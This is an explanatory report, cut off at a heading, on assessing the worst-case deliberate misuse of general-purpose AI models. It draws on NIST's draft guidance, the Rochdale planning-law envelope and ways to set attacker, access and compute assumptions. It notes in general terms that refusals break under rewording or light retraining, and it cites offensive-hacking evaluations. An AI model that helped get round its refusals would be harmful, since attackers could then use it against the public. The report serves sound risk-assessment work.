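# Assessing the worst-case misuses of general-purpose AI models that have no specified use

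## Why a model with no stated use is hard to assess

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and people can build it into many products, including ones its developer never considered. Familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, where one model may draft letters, translate contracts, write software and explain chemistry. Developers generally release such a model without saying what it is for, though their terms of service forbid certain uses. An assessment of worst-case misuse is an attempt to estimate, before release, how much harm someone could deliberately do with the model, so that the developer can decide whether to release it and on what terms. The practice draws on product safety and computer security, and its methods are still new.

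Misuse here means a person or group deliberately using a model to cause harm. It excludes accidents, such as a chatbot giving a parent the wrong drug dose. It also excludes cases where an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools, often without a person approving each step) does something nobody asked it to do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates misuse from unintended agent behavior. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans a separate document on agents that take unintended actions outside their task during training and evaluation.

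### How product safety normally works

A safety engineer starts from a product's intended use. The maker of an electric heater, for example, specifies that it is for warming a room while standing upright on the floor, plugged into a household socket. The engineer then adds reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the maker does not intend but can readily predict from how people behave, such as drying socks on the heater. Misuse in this sense need not be malicious. For each way things can go wrong, the engineer estimates how severe the injury would be and how often it would happen, and then reduces the risk, preferably by changing the design and otherwise with guards and warnings.

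Suppose, using invented numbers, that drying socks starts a fire in one heater in 500,000 each year, and that households own two million of the heaters. The maker should expect four fires a year. A cut-out switch that prevents nine fires in ten reduces that to one fire every two and a half years, and people can then argue about whether that is tolerable. The maker can only calculate this because it knows roughly how many people own the heater and what they do with it.

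Crash testing also depends on knowing how a product will be used. The US road-safety regulator crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Crashing into a wall is a sensible test because everybody knows what cars are for and what they tend to hit.

In a risk assessment of a general-purpose model, the intended use is left blank or given as something like "any lawful purpose", which is about as uninformative. This makes the later steps hard to carry out. Engineers identify foreseeable misuse by asking how people will depart from the intended use, which they can't do if no use is specified. Nor can they count the users who will do a given thing with the model when nobody knows what things users will do. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation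 Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), a set of draft voluntary guidelines, lists as its first difficulty that people can use a model in fields and systems its developer did not expressly consider, which makes misuse hard to anticipate, measure and monitor.

A developer could declare an intended use, and some publish lists of permitted and forbidden uses. This helps with honest customers but does little to stop someone who means harm, because redirecting a language model takes only a few typed sentences.

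Kitchen knives and hammers also have many uses, and they are sold without a worst-case study. AI models differ partly in scale, since one person with a knife can reach only so many people, and partly in how well their capabilities are understood. People have known for a very long time what a knife can do, but on the day a new model is released, its developer does not know everything it can do.

### The basic terms

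People often say "the AI" when they mean a model, a system or a deployment. A model is a large file of numbers set by training, which engineers call weights or parameters, together with the code that runs it. A system is a model plus whatever is built around it, such as a chat window, standing instructions, filters or access to the web. A deployment makes a model or system available to particular people on particular terms. The same weights might be used in a tutoring app for schools, offered to programmers through a paid interface, and posted on a public download page. In the last case the model is open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot recall it.

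Misuse that is easy in one deployment may be hard in another, so a test result means little unless the tester states what was tested. NIST suggests that testers consider testing the model alone, the model with its safeguards, and the model inside a finished product. When a model has no stated use, many of those products do not exist yet and so cannot be tested.

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Harm is injury or damage to people, property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For example, a model's ability to find unknown flaws in hospital software is a hazard. If an attacker uses those flaws to shut down a hospital's computers, patients who go untreated as a result suffer harm. The risk depends on how probable that attack is and how many patients it would affect, and neither can be determined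 from the model's ability alone.

What a model can do differs from what it tends to do. Most commercial models tend to refuse requests for help with a weapon because their developers trained them to, but they may still be capable of giving useful help. The tendency matters a great deal for accidents, since the user takes whatever the model ordinarily produces, but a determined attacker keeps trying. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, and each new wording is an independent attempt, someone who tries 300 wordings has about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer ($1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$). Real attempts are not independent, and one answer may be useless, but a high refusal rate is still not very reassuring, so an assessor of misuse looks hard at capability.

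A few more terms recur throughout the subject:

- A threat actor is the kind of person or group that the assessor assumes will misuse the model, described by skill, resources and time. A bored teenager and a state intelligence service are both threat actors, and they need very different help.
- A safeguard is a measure that makes misuse harder, such as trained refusals, filters on what goes in and comes out, checks on who the user is, or monitoring.
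- Uplift is the improvement in what a person can achieve with the model compared with doing without it.
- Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other means already make possible. If a search engine already gives an attacker the same help, the marginal risk is small, however alarming the model's answer looks on the page.

### What NIST lists as difficult

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then the part of NIST that dealt with advanced AI, wrote AI 800-1 mainly for the companies that first develop a model. It covers "dual-use foundation models", where "dual-use" means having the potential for both benefit and harm. The definition comes from a 2023 executive order and is narrower than "general-purpose model". A model qualifies if it has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, is applicable across many contexts, and either performs at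 a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health or could easily be modified to do so. The guidelines address deliberate harm to public safety and national security, not accidents.

NIST names six difficulties besides generality. The one public argument most often overlooks is that the model is only one element of the risk. Serious harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Somebody who wants to release a toxic chemical needs precursors, equipment, a place to work and a way to disperse the product. NIST adds that attackers may already have tools that suit them better than a language model, and that existing controls on physical materials may affect the real risk substantially more than anything about the model. An assessor who checks only whether the model answered the question will therefore tend to overstate the danger.

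Capabilities are also hard to predict before training is finished. More data, computation and parameters often make a model better, but NIST describes these as heuristics of limited precision with an uncertain relationship to misuse. In its draft, NIST suggests comparing the planned model with proxy models, which are models already in use with similar abilities, and stating how uncertain the comparison is. This works tolerably for modest improvements over the proxy but is weakest for large ones, when a forecast would be most useful.

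A testing team also has to imitate an attacker, but a company may lack the time, equipment or unusual expertise that a real attacker has. Some tests would themselves be dangerous or unethical, such as making a volatile substance, or sexual images of a real person without consent, to find out whether a model helps. Testers use safer substitute tasks instead, but success on one task may not predict much about success on another, even when the two look related. NIST gives the example of a cheap early test that suggests a dangerous ability, which a more rigorous and realistic test then fails to confirm. Tests can also make a model look safer than it is if the testers put in too little effort, so NIST asks evaluators to allow for any gap between their own effort and what an attacker could do.

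The expertise needed to test for the worst misuses is scarce. People who know how someone might build a biological weapon guard that knowledge closely, and many of them do not work for AI companies. A developer without access to them cannot design a good test or interpret the result properly.

Safeguards are also unreliable. A model trained to decline harmful requests will often comply when an attacker rewords the request or adds text to it, and NIST notes that few techniques exist for judging whether a safeguard would hold up under real conditions. An assessor therefore has to test a model's safeguards rather than assume they work.

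These difficulties can bias the assessment in either direction. Ignoring the rest of the chain makes the risk look too large, while imitating attackers poorly and trusting brittle safeguards make it look too small. An assessor therefore cannot correct for them by adding a general margin of caution at the end. The assessor needs to record each assumption where it is made, so that others can see whether it raises or lowers the estimated risk.

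### Whether the NIST draft is still current

NIST's guidelines for managing misuse risk are still a draft. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency released the first version in July 2024 and the second on 15 January 2025, after more than 70 experts commented. It took further comments until 15 March 2025. Five days after the second release, President Trump revoked the executive order that the draft relies on for its definition of a dual-use foundation model.

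NIST's public listings show no final version of AI 800-1, and no replacement or withdrawal. The second draft was still on NIST's list of current drafts in March 2026, but this is weak evidence that it remains current, because the list also includes the July 2024 draft it superseded. In November 2026, the NIST news page for the centre showed newer documents in the same series but no final AI 800-1. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that one of these, AI 800-2, covers running automated benchmark tests on language models, so it is not a successor to AI 800-1, despite its number.

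The body that wrote the draft became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. Its stated mission still includes voluntary guidelines and evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the center had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year. The draft seems to be stalled rather than abandoned. Its list of difficulties is still a useful account of the technical problem, but no developer has to follow the draft, and it would be wrong to cite it as settled US policy.

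### Possible, likely and happening

Much disagreement about AI misuse comes from people answering different questions, each of which needs its own evidence: what misuse is possible, what is likely, and what is happening now.

Capability tests can show that a model, when pushed hard, produces working attack software or sound advice on a dangerous procedure, but not that anybody will use it that way. NIST asks developers to judge the likelihood of misuse by considering how many malicious actors there may be, what they want and are able to do, what physical barriers they face and how well prepared society is to defend itself. Capability doesn't determine likelihood, because a model might give excellent help with a crime that almost nobody wants to commit, or mediocre help with one that thousands of people attempt every week.

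NIST's draft treats AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent as current harms, and help with a biological or chemical weapon as a potential future one. Evidence of current harms comes from incident reports, police cases and records of accounts that companies have closed. These records have large gaps, because a company can monitor its own service but cannot see what people do with downloaded weights on their own computers. A model that hasn't been released has no such records, so assessors have only those of its nearest predecessors.

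Whether a misuse can happen, whether it has happened and whether it will happen are separate questions, and confusing them produces bad arguments on both sides. A clean record is weak evidence that a rare disaster is impossible, since one with a 2% chance each year has about a nine in ten chance of not occurring in five years. A test that shows a model can help with a misuse covers only one of the steps needed for that misuse to happen. A worst-case assessment starts with what is possible because there is so little evidence on the other two questions before release, but the developer also needs a view on likelihood to decide whether to release the model.

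### The order of work

Without an intended use to start from, the assessor can borrow a method from planning law. Planners sometimes have to judge a building project before its details are fixed, so they judge the worst that its stated limits would allow. For an AI model, those limits (the envelope) cover who will have access and what tools, resources and time they will have. Once the limits are written down, the assessor lists and ranks the misuses possible within them, then tests how much the model can contribute, at most, to the worst of them. The assessor next compares this with what attackers can already do without the model and estimates the harm, stating the assumptions behind the estimate. The developer then uses the assessment to decide whether to release the model, on what terms, and how to keep its actual use within the assumed limits. When somebody later builds the model into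 a particular product, that use needs its own assessment, which can examine the real users and surroundings.

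## How planning law assesses projects whose details are not fixed

The developer of an industrial estate may need permission for the whole site years before the last tenant signs a lease, and the tenants will largely determine the size and use of the buildings. In England and Wales, the developer can apply by stating limits on these details rather than fixing them. Planners call the worst-case method for judging such applications the Rochdale envelope, after a town near Manchester where residents twice went to court over a business park. The residents won the first case and lost the second, and the method comes from changes the developers and the local council made between the two.

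### The two Rochdale cases

In February 1998 two developers applied to build Kingsway Business Park on a 213-hectare site between Rochdale and the M62 motorway, which they expected to take about 15 years. They asked for outline permission, which settles whether a development may go ahead and leaves matters such as siting, design and landscaping for the council to approve later. Planners call their kind of application a bare outline because it left all of these matters open.

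The park was large enough to need an environmental statement, which describes a development, its likely significant effects and the measures that would reduce them. The consultants who wrote it needed something definite to assess, so they used a masterplan and a table of land uses that the developers had supplied for illustration only. The table showed 113.6 hectares of built development with 356,880 square metres of floor space, and another 32 hectares for recreation.

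The council granted permission that August but did not hold the developers to the masterplan or the table. Its conditions withheld approval of the masterplan, required a new layout later, and cut the land for warehouses from the 45.4 hectares in the table to 30.8. That cut left more room for other buildings than the consultants had allowed for.

Residents challenged the permission in the High Court in *R. v Rochdale M.B.C* (1999), usually known as *Tew* after one of them, and Mr Justice Sullivan quashed it. The council had permitted a different development from the one the consultants had assessed. The permission set no overall limit on floor space, so nobody could work out from it how big the park would be.

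The council had argued that it could deal with any harm when it approved the details. The judge held that this would be too late because outline permission settles the principle, so a council that later discovered serious harm, and found no adequate way to reduce it, could not stop the project. The public would also have weaker rights to comment by then. But the High Court accepted in *Tew* that the consultants could assess a range of possible floor areas, and that the council could impose conditions to keep the park within that range.

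The developers submitted a new, much fuller application in July 1999. A schedule gave the land use, floor space and maximum building height for each of 20 plots. Plot T, for instance, would hold a single warehouse of 80,412 square metres, 25 metres high, with 804 parking spaces. A new masterplan showed where the buildings would go, and a 63-page framework set out principles for their design. The developers had still not designed the outside of any building, and on 13 of the plots they had not fixed the siting or the access. The consultants wrote a new environmental statement based on these documents, and the council granted permission again, this time on conditions that held the developers to the layout, the heights and the measures for reducing harm.

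Milne, one of the residents, challenged the second permission and lost. In *R v Rochdale Metropolitan Borough Council ex parte Milne* (2000), the same High Court judge accepted that a business park has to evolve with demand. Detailed drawings of every building would have been "an immensely detailed work of fiction", because nobody could know what tenants would want a decade later. He approved the flexible application subject to three requirements: the application must state that details will evolve within clearly defined parameters, the assessment must take account of that evolution, and the authority must impose conditions that keep the development within those parameters.

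So the developers could win without settling everything, but they had to state limits, have the consultants assess the park based on those limits, and accept a permission that contained them.

### The envelope as a procedure

The Planning Inspectorate examines applications for major infrastructure such as power stations and offshore wind farms. Its guidance to applicants, Advice Note Nine, appears in the Planning Inspectorate's *Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects* (2018). It comes down to five steps:

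1. Justify the flexibility. The developer explains which details are still open, why, and for how long. The Inspectorate expects developers to settle as much as they can before applying, and warns them not to use the envelope as a blanket excuse for a thin description.
2. Define the parameters. These are stated limits on the features that remain open, such as the maximum height of a power station's chimney. They must be detailed enough for someone to assess the likely significant effects.
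3. Assess the worst combination. The assessor works out which values of the parameters would together do the most harm, and assesses the project on that basis.
4. Check interactions. Noise and air pollution may each be tolerable for a colony of birds but harmful together. Effects that are minor in one project may also become significant when a neighbouring project adds to them.
5. Bind the consent to the assessment. The legal order granting permission must not allow anything beyond the parameters that the developer requested and assessed.

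The procedure discourages developers from asking for wider limits than they need, because wider limits mean a more severe worst case and more expensive measures to deal with it. According to the High Court in *Milne*, the authority can also demand more detail or refuse consent if it thinks the developer has asked for more flexibility than the project needs. The Planning Inspectorate adds that a robust assessment may not be possible if a large number of parameters are undecided.

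### How bad the worst case has to be

Milne's barrister objected to worst-case assessment in principle. He argued that the regulations required an assessment of the *likely* significant effects, and that a worst case is by definition not the likely one. He also said that environmental assessment is meant to get the best result for the environment, and that checking whether the worst result is tolerable is a different and lesser exercise.

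The judge disagreed. The effects of a project that will take many years are uncertain, and an assessor may only be able to estimate a wide range for them. Assuming the worst effects in that range is a cautious way to describe what is likely, and measures designed for those effects will also work for milder ones.

But he did not require the assessor to consider everything that could conceivably go wrong. The consultants did not have to assess a "rainbow coloured" warehouse on plot T, because the council was unlikely to approve one, though in theory it might. They could also assume that the bodies that control noise, dust and pollution would do their jobs reasonably competently. The consultants had defined the worst case for details still to be decided as the minimum standard that a reasonable council might insist on.

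The Rochdale method uses "worst case" to mean the worst plausible case, which is the most harmful outcome within stated limits that credible evidence supports. This differs from the worst conceivable case, which has no natural stopping point because someone can always imagine further harm. Deciding what counts as plausible is difficult, and in *Milne* the court left most of that decision to the council's judgment.

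### Why a wind farm has several worst cases

Offshore wind operators routinely use the envelope because they rarely know which turbines they will buy until some time after they get consent. The figures here are invented for illustration.

Suppose a developer wants to build a 1,200-megawatt offshore wind farm. It might buy 100 turbines of 12 megawatts each, with blades reaching 250 metres above the sea, or 60 turbines of 20 megawatts each, reaching 310 metres. It also has not decided between two kinds of foundation. One is a steel pile, which takes a day to hammer into the seabed for each turbine. The other is a heavy concrete base that sits on the seabed, 50 metres across for the smaller turbine and 60 metres for the larger. Assume also that the landscape assessors think the turbines' height affects the view from shore more than their number does.

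| What the project affects | Worst design | Compared with the other turbine size |
|---|---|---|
| View from the shore | 60 large turbines, either foundation | 310 metres high, against 250 |
| Porpoises, which avoid loud underwater noise | 100 small turbines on piles | 100 days of hammering, against 60 |
| Animals living on the seabed | 100 small turbines on concrete bases | 0.20 square kilometres covered, against 0.17 |

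No single design is worst for all three. An assessor who used the tallest turbines as the worst case throughout would understate the hammering that harms porpoises by 40 days. The consultants in *Milne* explained that the definition of the worst case might differ from one environmental effect to another.

A larger turbine may also need a thicker pile and heavier hammer blows, so the design that disturbs porpoises for the fewest days might injure more of those nearby on any one day. If so, there are two worst cases for porpoises alone, one for disturbance and one for injury.

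A consent that sets a separate maximum for each feature can permit combinations that nobody plans to build, and the assessor has to assess whatever the consent permits. For example, a consent for up to 100 turbines with a height of up to 310 metres would allow the developer to build 100 of the tallest. A further limit of 1,200 megawatts on total output would rule this out, because 100 of the tallest turbines would produce 2,000 megawatts.

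### Two American rules on worst cases

American regulators have drawn the line between plausible and conceivable in other ways. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of certain actions before taking them. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, issued regulations under the Act in 1978. If an agency lacked important information and could not reasonably get it, the regulations required the agency to do a worst-case analysis and give some indication of how probable the worst case was.

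Critics complained that this duty invited endless speculation. In 1986 CEQ replaced it with a test of evidence. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, but only if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it did not rest on pure conjecture. For example, an agency reviewing a dam would have to consider an earthquake of a size the local fault could produce, even if geologists expected one only every thousand years. It could ignore an earthquake ten times stronger if there was no geological evidence for one.

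The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute about a proposed ski resort in Washington State and its effect on a herd of mule deer. It held that the Act itself does not require a worst-case analysis. Saren's *Using AI in NEPA Review* cites the same decision for the more general principle that agencies must take a "hard look" at an action's consequences, but that the Act does not dictate their decision.

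A weakness of the evidence test is that evidence about a rare disaster may be missing either because the disaster is very unlikely or because nobody has looked. An agency that treats these cases alike will overlook the hazards it understands least. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, some environmentalists and legal scholars called for more worst-case analysis. Aagaard reports those calls in *A Functional Approach to Risks and Uncertainties Under NEPA* and describes the law's treatment of risk and uncertainty as largely ad hoc.

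Neither version is still in force, because CEQ has removed all of its NEPA regulations. It did so through an interim rule, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), and a final rule followed on 8 January 2026, according to the Council's *CEQ NEPA Rulemaking*. Individual agencies have cut back too. The Interior Department rescinded more than 80% of its own NEPA regulations in February 2026 and now publishes its policies in a handbook, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. The Act and the Supreme Court's reading of it still apply. The 1986 wording remains a sensible standard for deciding what is plausible, but it is no longer a federal rule.

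The Environmental Protection Agency's 1996 rule on chemical accidents requires the operator of a plant holding large amounts of certain dangerous substances to describe two kinds of accident. The first is a worst case that follows a formula. For a toxic gas, the operator assumes that the largest vessel fails and empties in ten minutes, in calm weather that lets the cloud linger. A tank holding 90 tonnes of chlorine would therefore release nine tonnes a minute. The operator does not have to show that this is probable. The second must be a more likely accident, such as a split hose, that would still carry the gas beyond the plant's fence.

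The two scenarios also differ in which safety equipment the operator may count. In the worst case, the operator may count only passive protection, which works without power or human action, such as a wall around a tank. In the more likely case, the operator may also count active protection, such as automatic shut-off valves. The emergency services need both scenarios to learn how large a disaster they could face and what they are more likely to deal with.

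### The case for applying the method to AI

No published work appears to apply the Rochdale envelope to AI models by name. The comparison is therefore an analogy without support from case law or a regulator, and it has to be judged on its merits.

Like a planning applicant whose project is not fully designed, the developer of a general-purpose model wants permission, even if only from itself, for something that others will complete later in ways it cannot foresee. A description of every product that customers might build would be invented, as would drawings of every warehouse in Rochdale. But the model developer can still state the terms of access and look for the worst misuse possible under those terms.

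An AI developer could also easily make the mistake in *Tew*. Suppose a company tests a chatbot that refuses harmful requests, requires users to open an account, and filters its answers. The testers conclude that the risk of misuse is low. The company then posts the model's weights for public download. Anyone can now run the model without an account or a filter, and a modestly skilled person can train the refusals away. The test report may be accurate in every detail, but it describes the chatbot rather than the released weights, much as the first Rochdale statement described a masterplan that the council had declined to approve.

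The company could correct this in either of the ways that *Milne* suggests. It could test what it plans to release, which for an open-weight model includes versions with the refusals removed, or it could keep the original test and release only the chatbot.

The same reasoning covers changes after release. Rochdale council held the developers to their layout because a material change might have effects that nobody had assessed. Similarly, a company might assess a model that can only write text and later connect it to a web browser and a bank account. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies and civil-society groups, sets more demanding deployment guidelines as a model's capability and availability increase, and calls for renewed governance when a significant update expands what a model can do.

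An AI model will also have several worst cases, because the most dangerous form of release depends on the misuse. For fraud, it may be a cheap, fast chatbot open to millions of people, since criminals profit from volume. For a chemical weapon, it may be a downloadable model that one skilled chemist can retrain in private. Testers who examine only one form of release will probably miss the worst case for the other misuse.

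### The case against

An engineer can measure the limits in a planning consent, and a turbine built within a 310-metre height limit will stay within it. A model's capabilities have no comparable maximum, because users find better ways to prompt the model, connect it to new tools, or train it further, sometimes long after release. A developer therefore cannot use an envelope to guarantee that a model will perform no better than a second-year chemistry student. The developer can limit access and state assumptions about attackers and their resources, but testers must then estimate what the model can do within those limits, and their estimate may be too low.

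Conditions are harder to apply to AI models. Planning permission runs with the land, so a new owner takes on the conditions, and the council knows where the site is if someone breaks them. A company that hosts its own model has roughly similar control because it can close accounts or withdraw a feature. Nobody has that control over downloaded weights. The licence may prohibit weapons work, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning a chemical attack. The fifth step of the procedure therefore fails for an open-weight model, and the developer cannot assume any limit on use that depends on the user's cooperation. The developer can assume that attackers have little money or skill, but this is a forecast that it cannot enforce.

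The judge's treatment of the rainbow-coloured warehouse does not apply to AI models either. The consultants could leave it out because a sensible council would not approve it and no one was trying to make the park as ugly as possible. Someone misusing a model, however, may choose the most harmful option because it is harmful. A model's assessor can exclude a misuse if the assumed attacker could not carry it out, or if no credible evidence suggests that it would work. If most people would never want to do it, there will probably be fewer attempts, but that does not make the misuse implausible.

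Relying on other people's controls needs similar care. In Rochdale, the consultants could assume that pollution inspectors would be reasonably competent. An AI assessor should likewise count the controls on physical materials that NIST stresses. But an attacker, unlike most builders, might spend months looking for the one inspector who can be fooled. The chemical-accident rule is a better precedent for this problem. Following it, the assessor can describe a worst case that counts only the protections an attacker could not switch off, and a more likely case that also counts refusals, filters and monitoring. With open weights, neither case would count the developer's own filters and monitoring.

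Planning law also separates the person who wants to build from the authority that gives permission. In *Milne* the council could have demanded more detail, and its decision could be challenged in court if it accepted too little. An AI developer often sets its own envelope, commissions the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. Some companies invite outside evaluators, but an evaluator who cannot refuse permission has less power than a planning committee.

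These objections weaken the analogy more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The procedure works fairly well for a model that the developer hosts, as long as the developer monitors its use and is prepared to restrict it. For an open-weight model, the first four steps are still useful, but the developer has to assess the release as though it were granting outline permission with no conditions and no later approvals. The envelope will then be very wide, perhaps too wide for anyone to assess with confidence. A planning authority in that position would ask for a narrower application or refuse the one it had. An AI developer can similarly narrow its own release by starting with restricted access, though no one else may be in a position to require it.

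## Setting the assumptions: access, attackers, resources and time

To write the envelope for an AI model, the assessor sets limits on seven parameters: the form of access, the safeguards counted, the changes users can make to the model, the tools they can connect to it, their computing budget, the threat actor, and the period covered. The developer can enforce some of these limits, but others are forecasts about people it does not know. The assessor should mark these as forecasts.

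### The worst case as a maximum

Let $m$ be the model and $e$ one complete set of conditions, such as hosted access, no retraining, $20,000 of computation, five criminals and a period of six months. Let $H(m, e)$ be the greatest harm that credible evidence supports under those conditions. If the envelope $E$ is the set of all conditions the assessor will consider, the worst plausible case is

$$W(m, E) = \max_{e \in E} H(m, e).$$

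Adding conditions to $E$ can raise this maximum but can't lower it. The maximum also doesn't limit the harm possible under conditions outside $E$. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst misuse of a model would cost its victims $2 million if the model is hosted and $9 million if its weights are downloadable. An envelope limited to hosted access gives $2 million. If someone then steals the weights, that figure is still correct for hosted access but no longer describes the situation.

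Testers can try only a few of the conditions in $E$, so the most harmful result they find may be below the true maximum. The most open form of access also doesn't always allow a given attacker to do the most harm. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. A poor, unskilled attacker might therefore do more harm through a cheap hosted service than with weights he can't afford to run.

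### Form of access

With public hosted access, the model runs on the developer's computers and anyone with an account can use it. With vetted access, the developer first checks who the users are and why they want the model. With open weights, anyone can download the model. Other arrangements fall between these, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of open-weight release that depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of each context.

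Open-weight models need their own set of assumptions, mainly because their release is irreversible. A developer that hosts a model can still release the weights later, but it cannot recall them after that, because copies will be on computers it doesn't know about. Deleting the download page does not remove those copies, and users may have altered and reposted some of them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that platforms that distribute large numbers of models, such as Hugging Face, struggle to identify and remove even those that break the platforms' own rules.

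A developer that misjudges a hosted model can act once it notices the mistake, but a mistake about an open-weight model lasts for as long as anybody wants to use the model. Open weights also let outside researchers examine the model and let defenders run it on their own systems. The release decision should take those benefits into account, but they are not a reason to assume a narrower range of access, attackers, resources or time.

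An assessor who sets an envelope for hosted access also assumes that nobody will steal the weights. If the developer could not stop the attackers it is worried about from stealing them, the assessor should include possession of the weights in the envelope too.

### Safeguards and modification

An assessor can describe both a worst case and a more likely case, as under the chemical-accident rule. This avoids ignoring safeguards, which gives the developer no credit for building good ones, and also avoids counting them in full, which assumes that attackers give up. The difference between the two results shows how much of the claimed safety depends on refusals, filters and monitoring.

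When a model's weights are open, refusals are the only safeguard left to add in the more likely case. Tse and colleagues report that an attacker can undo them by training the model on a small number of harmful examples.

Modification ranges from rewording a prompt to retraining the model's weights. A company that hosts its model can rule out retraining by not offering it. But some companies sell retraining as a service, and customers can use it to override the model's refusals without receiving the weights. The assessor of such a service can't assume that the model will stay unmodified.

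With open weights, the assessor also has to consider how other people will modify the model. A professional team can remove the refusals and repost the modified model, and someone with no technical skill can then download it. The assumed attacker's skill is therefore a poor guide to how heavily modified his copy will be.

### Tools and computing budget

A model that can only write text can advise on breaking into a network, while one connected to a command line can attempt it. In comments to NIST titled *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, recommends assessing a model's capabilities both in absolute terms and given particular tools and scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that feeds it instructions, stores its notes and carries out its commands.

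A developer decides which tools its own website offers, but it has much less control over customers who use the model through an API, because they can connect its output to any software they like. For API access, the assessment should cover any tool the assumed attacker could obtain.

The computing budget matters because a model often does better when it can work for longer or try again. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an imaginary attacker eight hours on one H100, a chip used in data centres. The attacker could use this time for repeated attempts, longer attempts, better prompts, a better working procedure, or retraining the model on its own successes. The model's score on a set of hacking puzzles rose by more than 40% relative to its starting level. The test set was small and easy, with 36 puzzles from a competition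 for high-school students, but the budget was also small. Assuming that the attacker had no outside help isolates the model's contribution, but it leaves out the reposted copies that a real attacker could download.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) let models use up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) on each attempt at a task. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A criminal group with $50,000 could pay for about 5,000 such attempts, so an assessor who stops at 10 million tokens to save money is assuming an attacker with unusually little money.

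AISI's *More compute, more capability* also reports the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, this rose from around 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to around four hours with 50 million. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound. Extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, as it can when testing an attack program. It made little difference on a set of health questions. Setting the budget therefore needs more care in an envelope for hacking than in one for medical advice.

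The number of attempts an attacker can make also depends on the target. As Wei and colleagues explain, an attacker can try a thousand times against a copy of a program on his own machine, but a live login page may lock him out after a few failures. The assessor should state which of these situations the assumptions allow.

The budget is clearest when stated in money rather than tokens, because money is what attackers have. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports results this way, counting a puzzle as solved at a given budget only if the model solved it for no more than that amount. However, prices fall, so the same $50,000 will probably buy more attempts next year.

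### Describing the attacker

Developers commonly describe attackers in a few words, such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects every such description from the safety policies of 12 AI developers as of April 2026. It covers misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

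The descriptions of attackers varied widely. The start-up Magic gave one of the most specific, a talented computer-science undergraduate who takes three months and spends $1 million on computation. Microsoft distinguished low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert actors. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either kind of misuse. Zhang also notes that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

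He proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Types prompts into an existing product | Does things with models that experts thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge (of biology or hacking, for example) | None that is relevant | Mastery, with original ideas |
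| Organizational capacity | One person or a few, sharing all the work | An institution of 100 people or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon, including preparation | Under 24 hours | More than six months |

An attacker profile then consists of six tiers. One of Zhang's two examples is a radicalized microbiology graduate who works alone, with little money, a university laboratory and several months. The other is a group of five criminals with moderate funds, some skill with AI and about a week. The two call for different tests, even though both might be described as "moderately capable". Testers should find out whether the model helps the graduate, who already knows the biology, with planning, and whether it can give the criminals the knowledge they lack about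 their target.

Zhang wants developers to write these profiles before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register a trial's methods in advance. This makes it harder to pick a convenient attacker after seeing the results. It also makes results comparable, because two companies that report "low uplift" may have assumed very different attackers.

The evidence behind the tiers is uneven. Zhang based the financial tiers partly on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. For time, he combined records of how long terrorists planned with records of how long hackers went undetected inside a network. As he acknowledges, these are different phases of an attack, and the hacking figures leave out preparation.

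The tiers are also easy to misapply. Zhang describes the criminal group as having "intermediate" skill with AI and rented infrastructure, but codes it in the "advanced" tier for skill and in the tier for infrastructure that a group owns and controls. An assessor who followed the codes would test against a stronger group than the one he describes.

Zhang checked the scheme himself against a published list of criteria for a good taxonomy. He did not run an evaluation with it or test whether two assessors would give the same attacker the same tiers. The scheme covers hacking and weapons of mass destruction, so it may not suit fraud or harassment. The six attributes are still a useful checklist, because an assessor who has to fill in all six will notice any that have been overlooked.

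### The period covered

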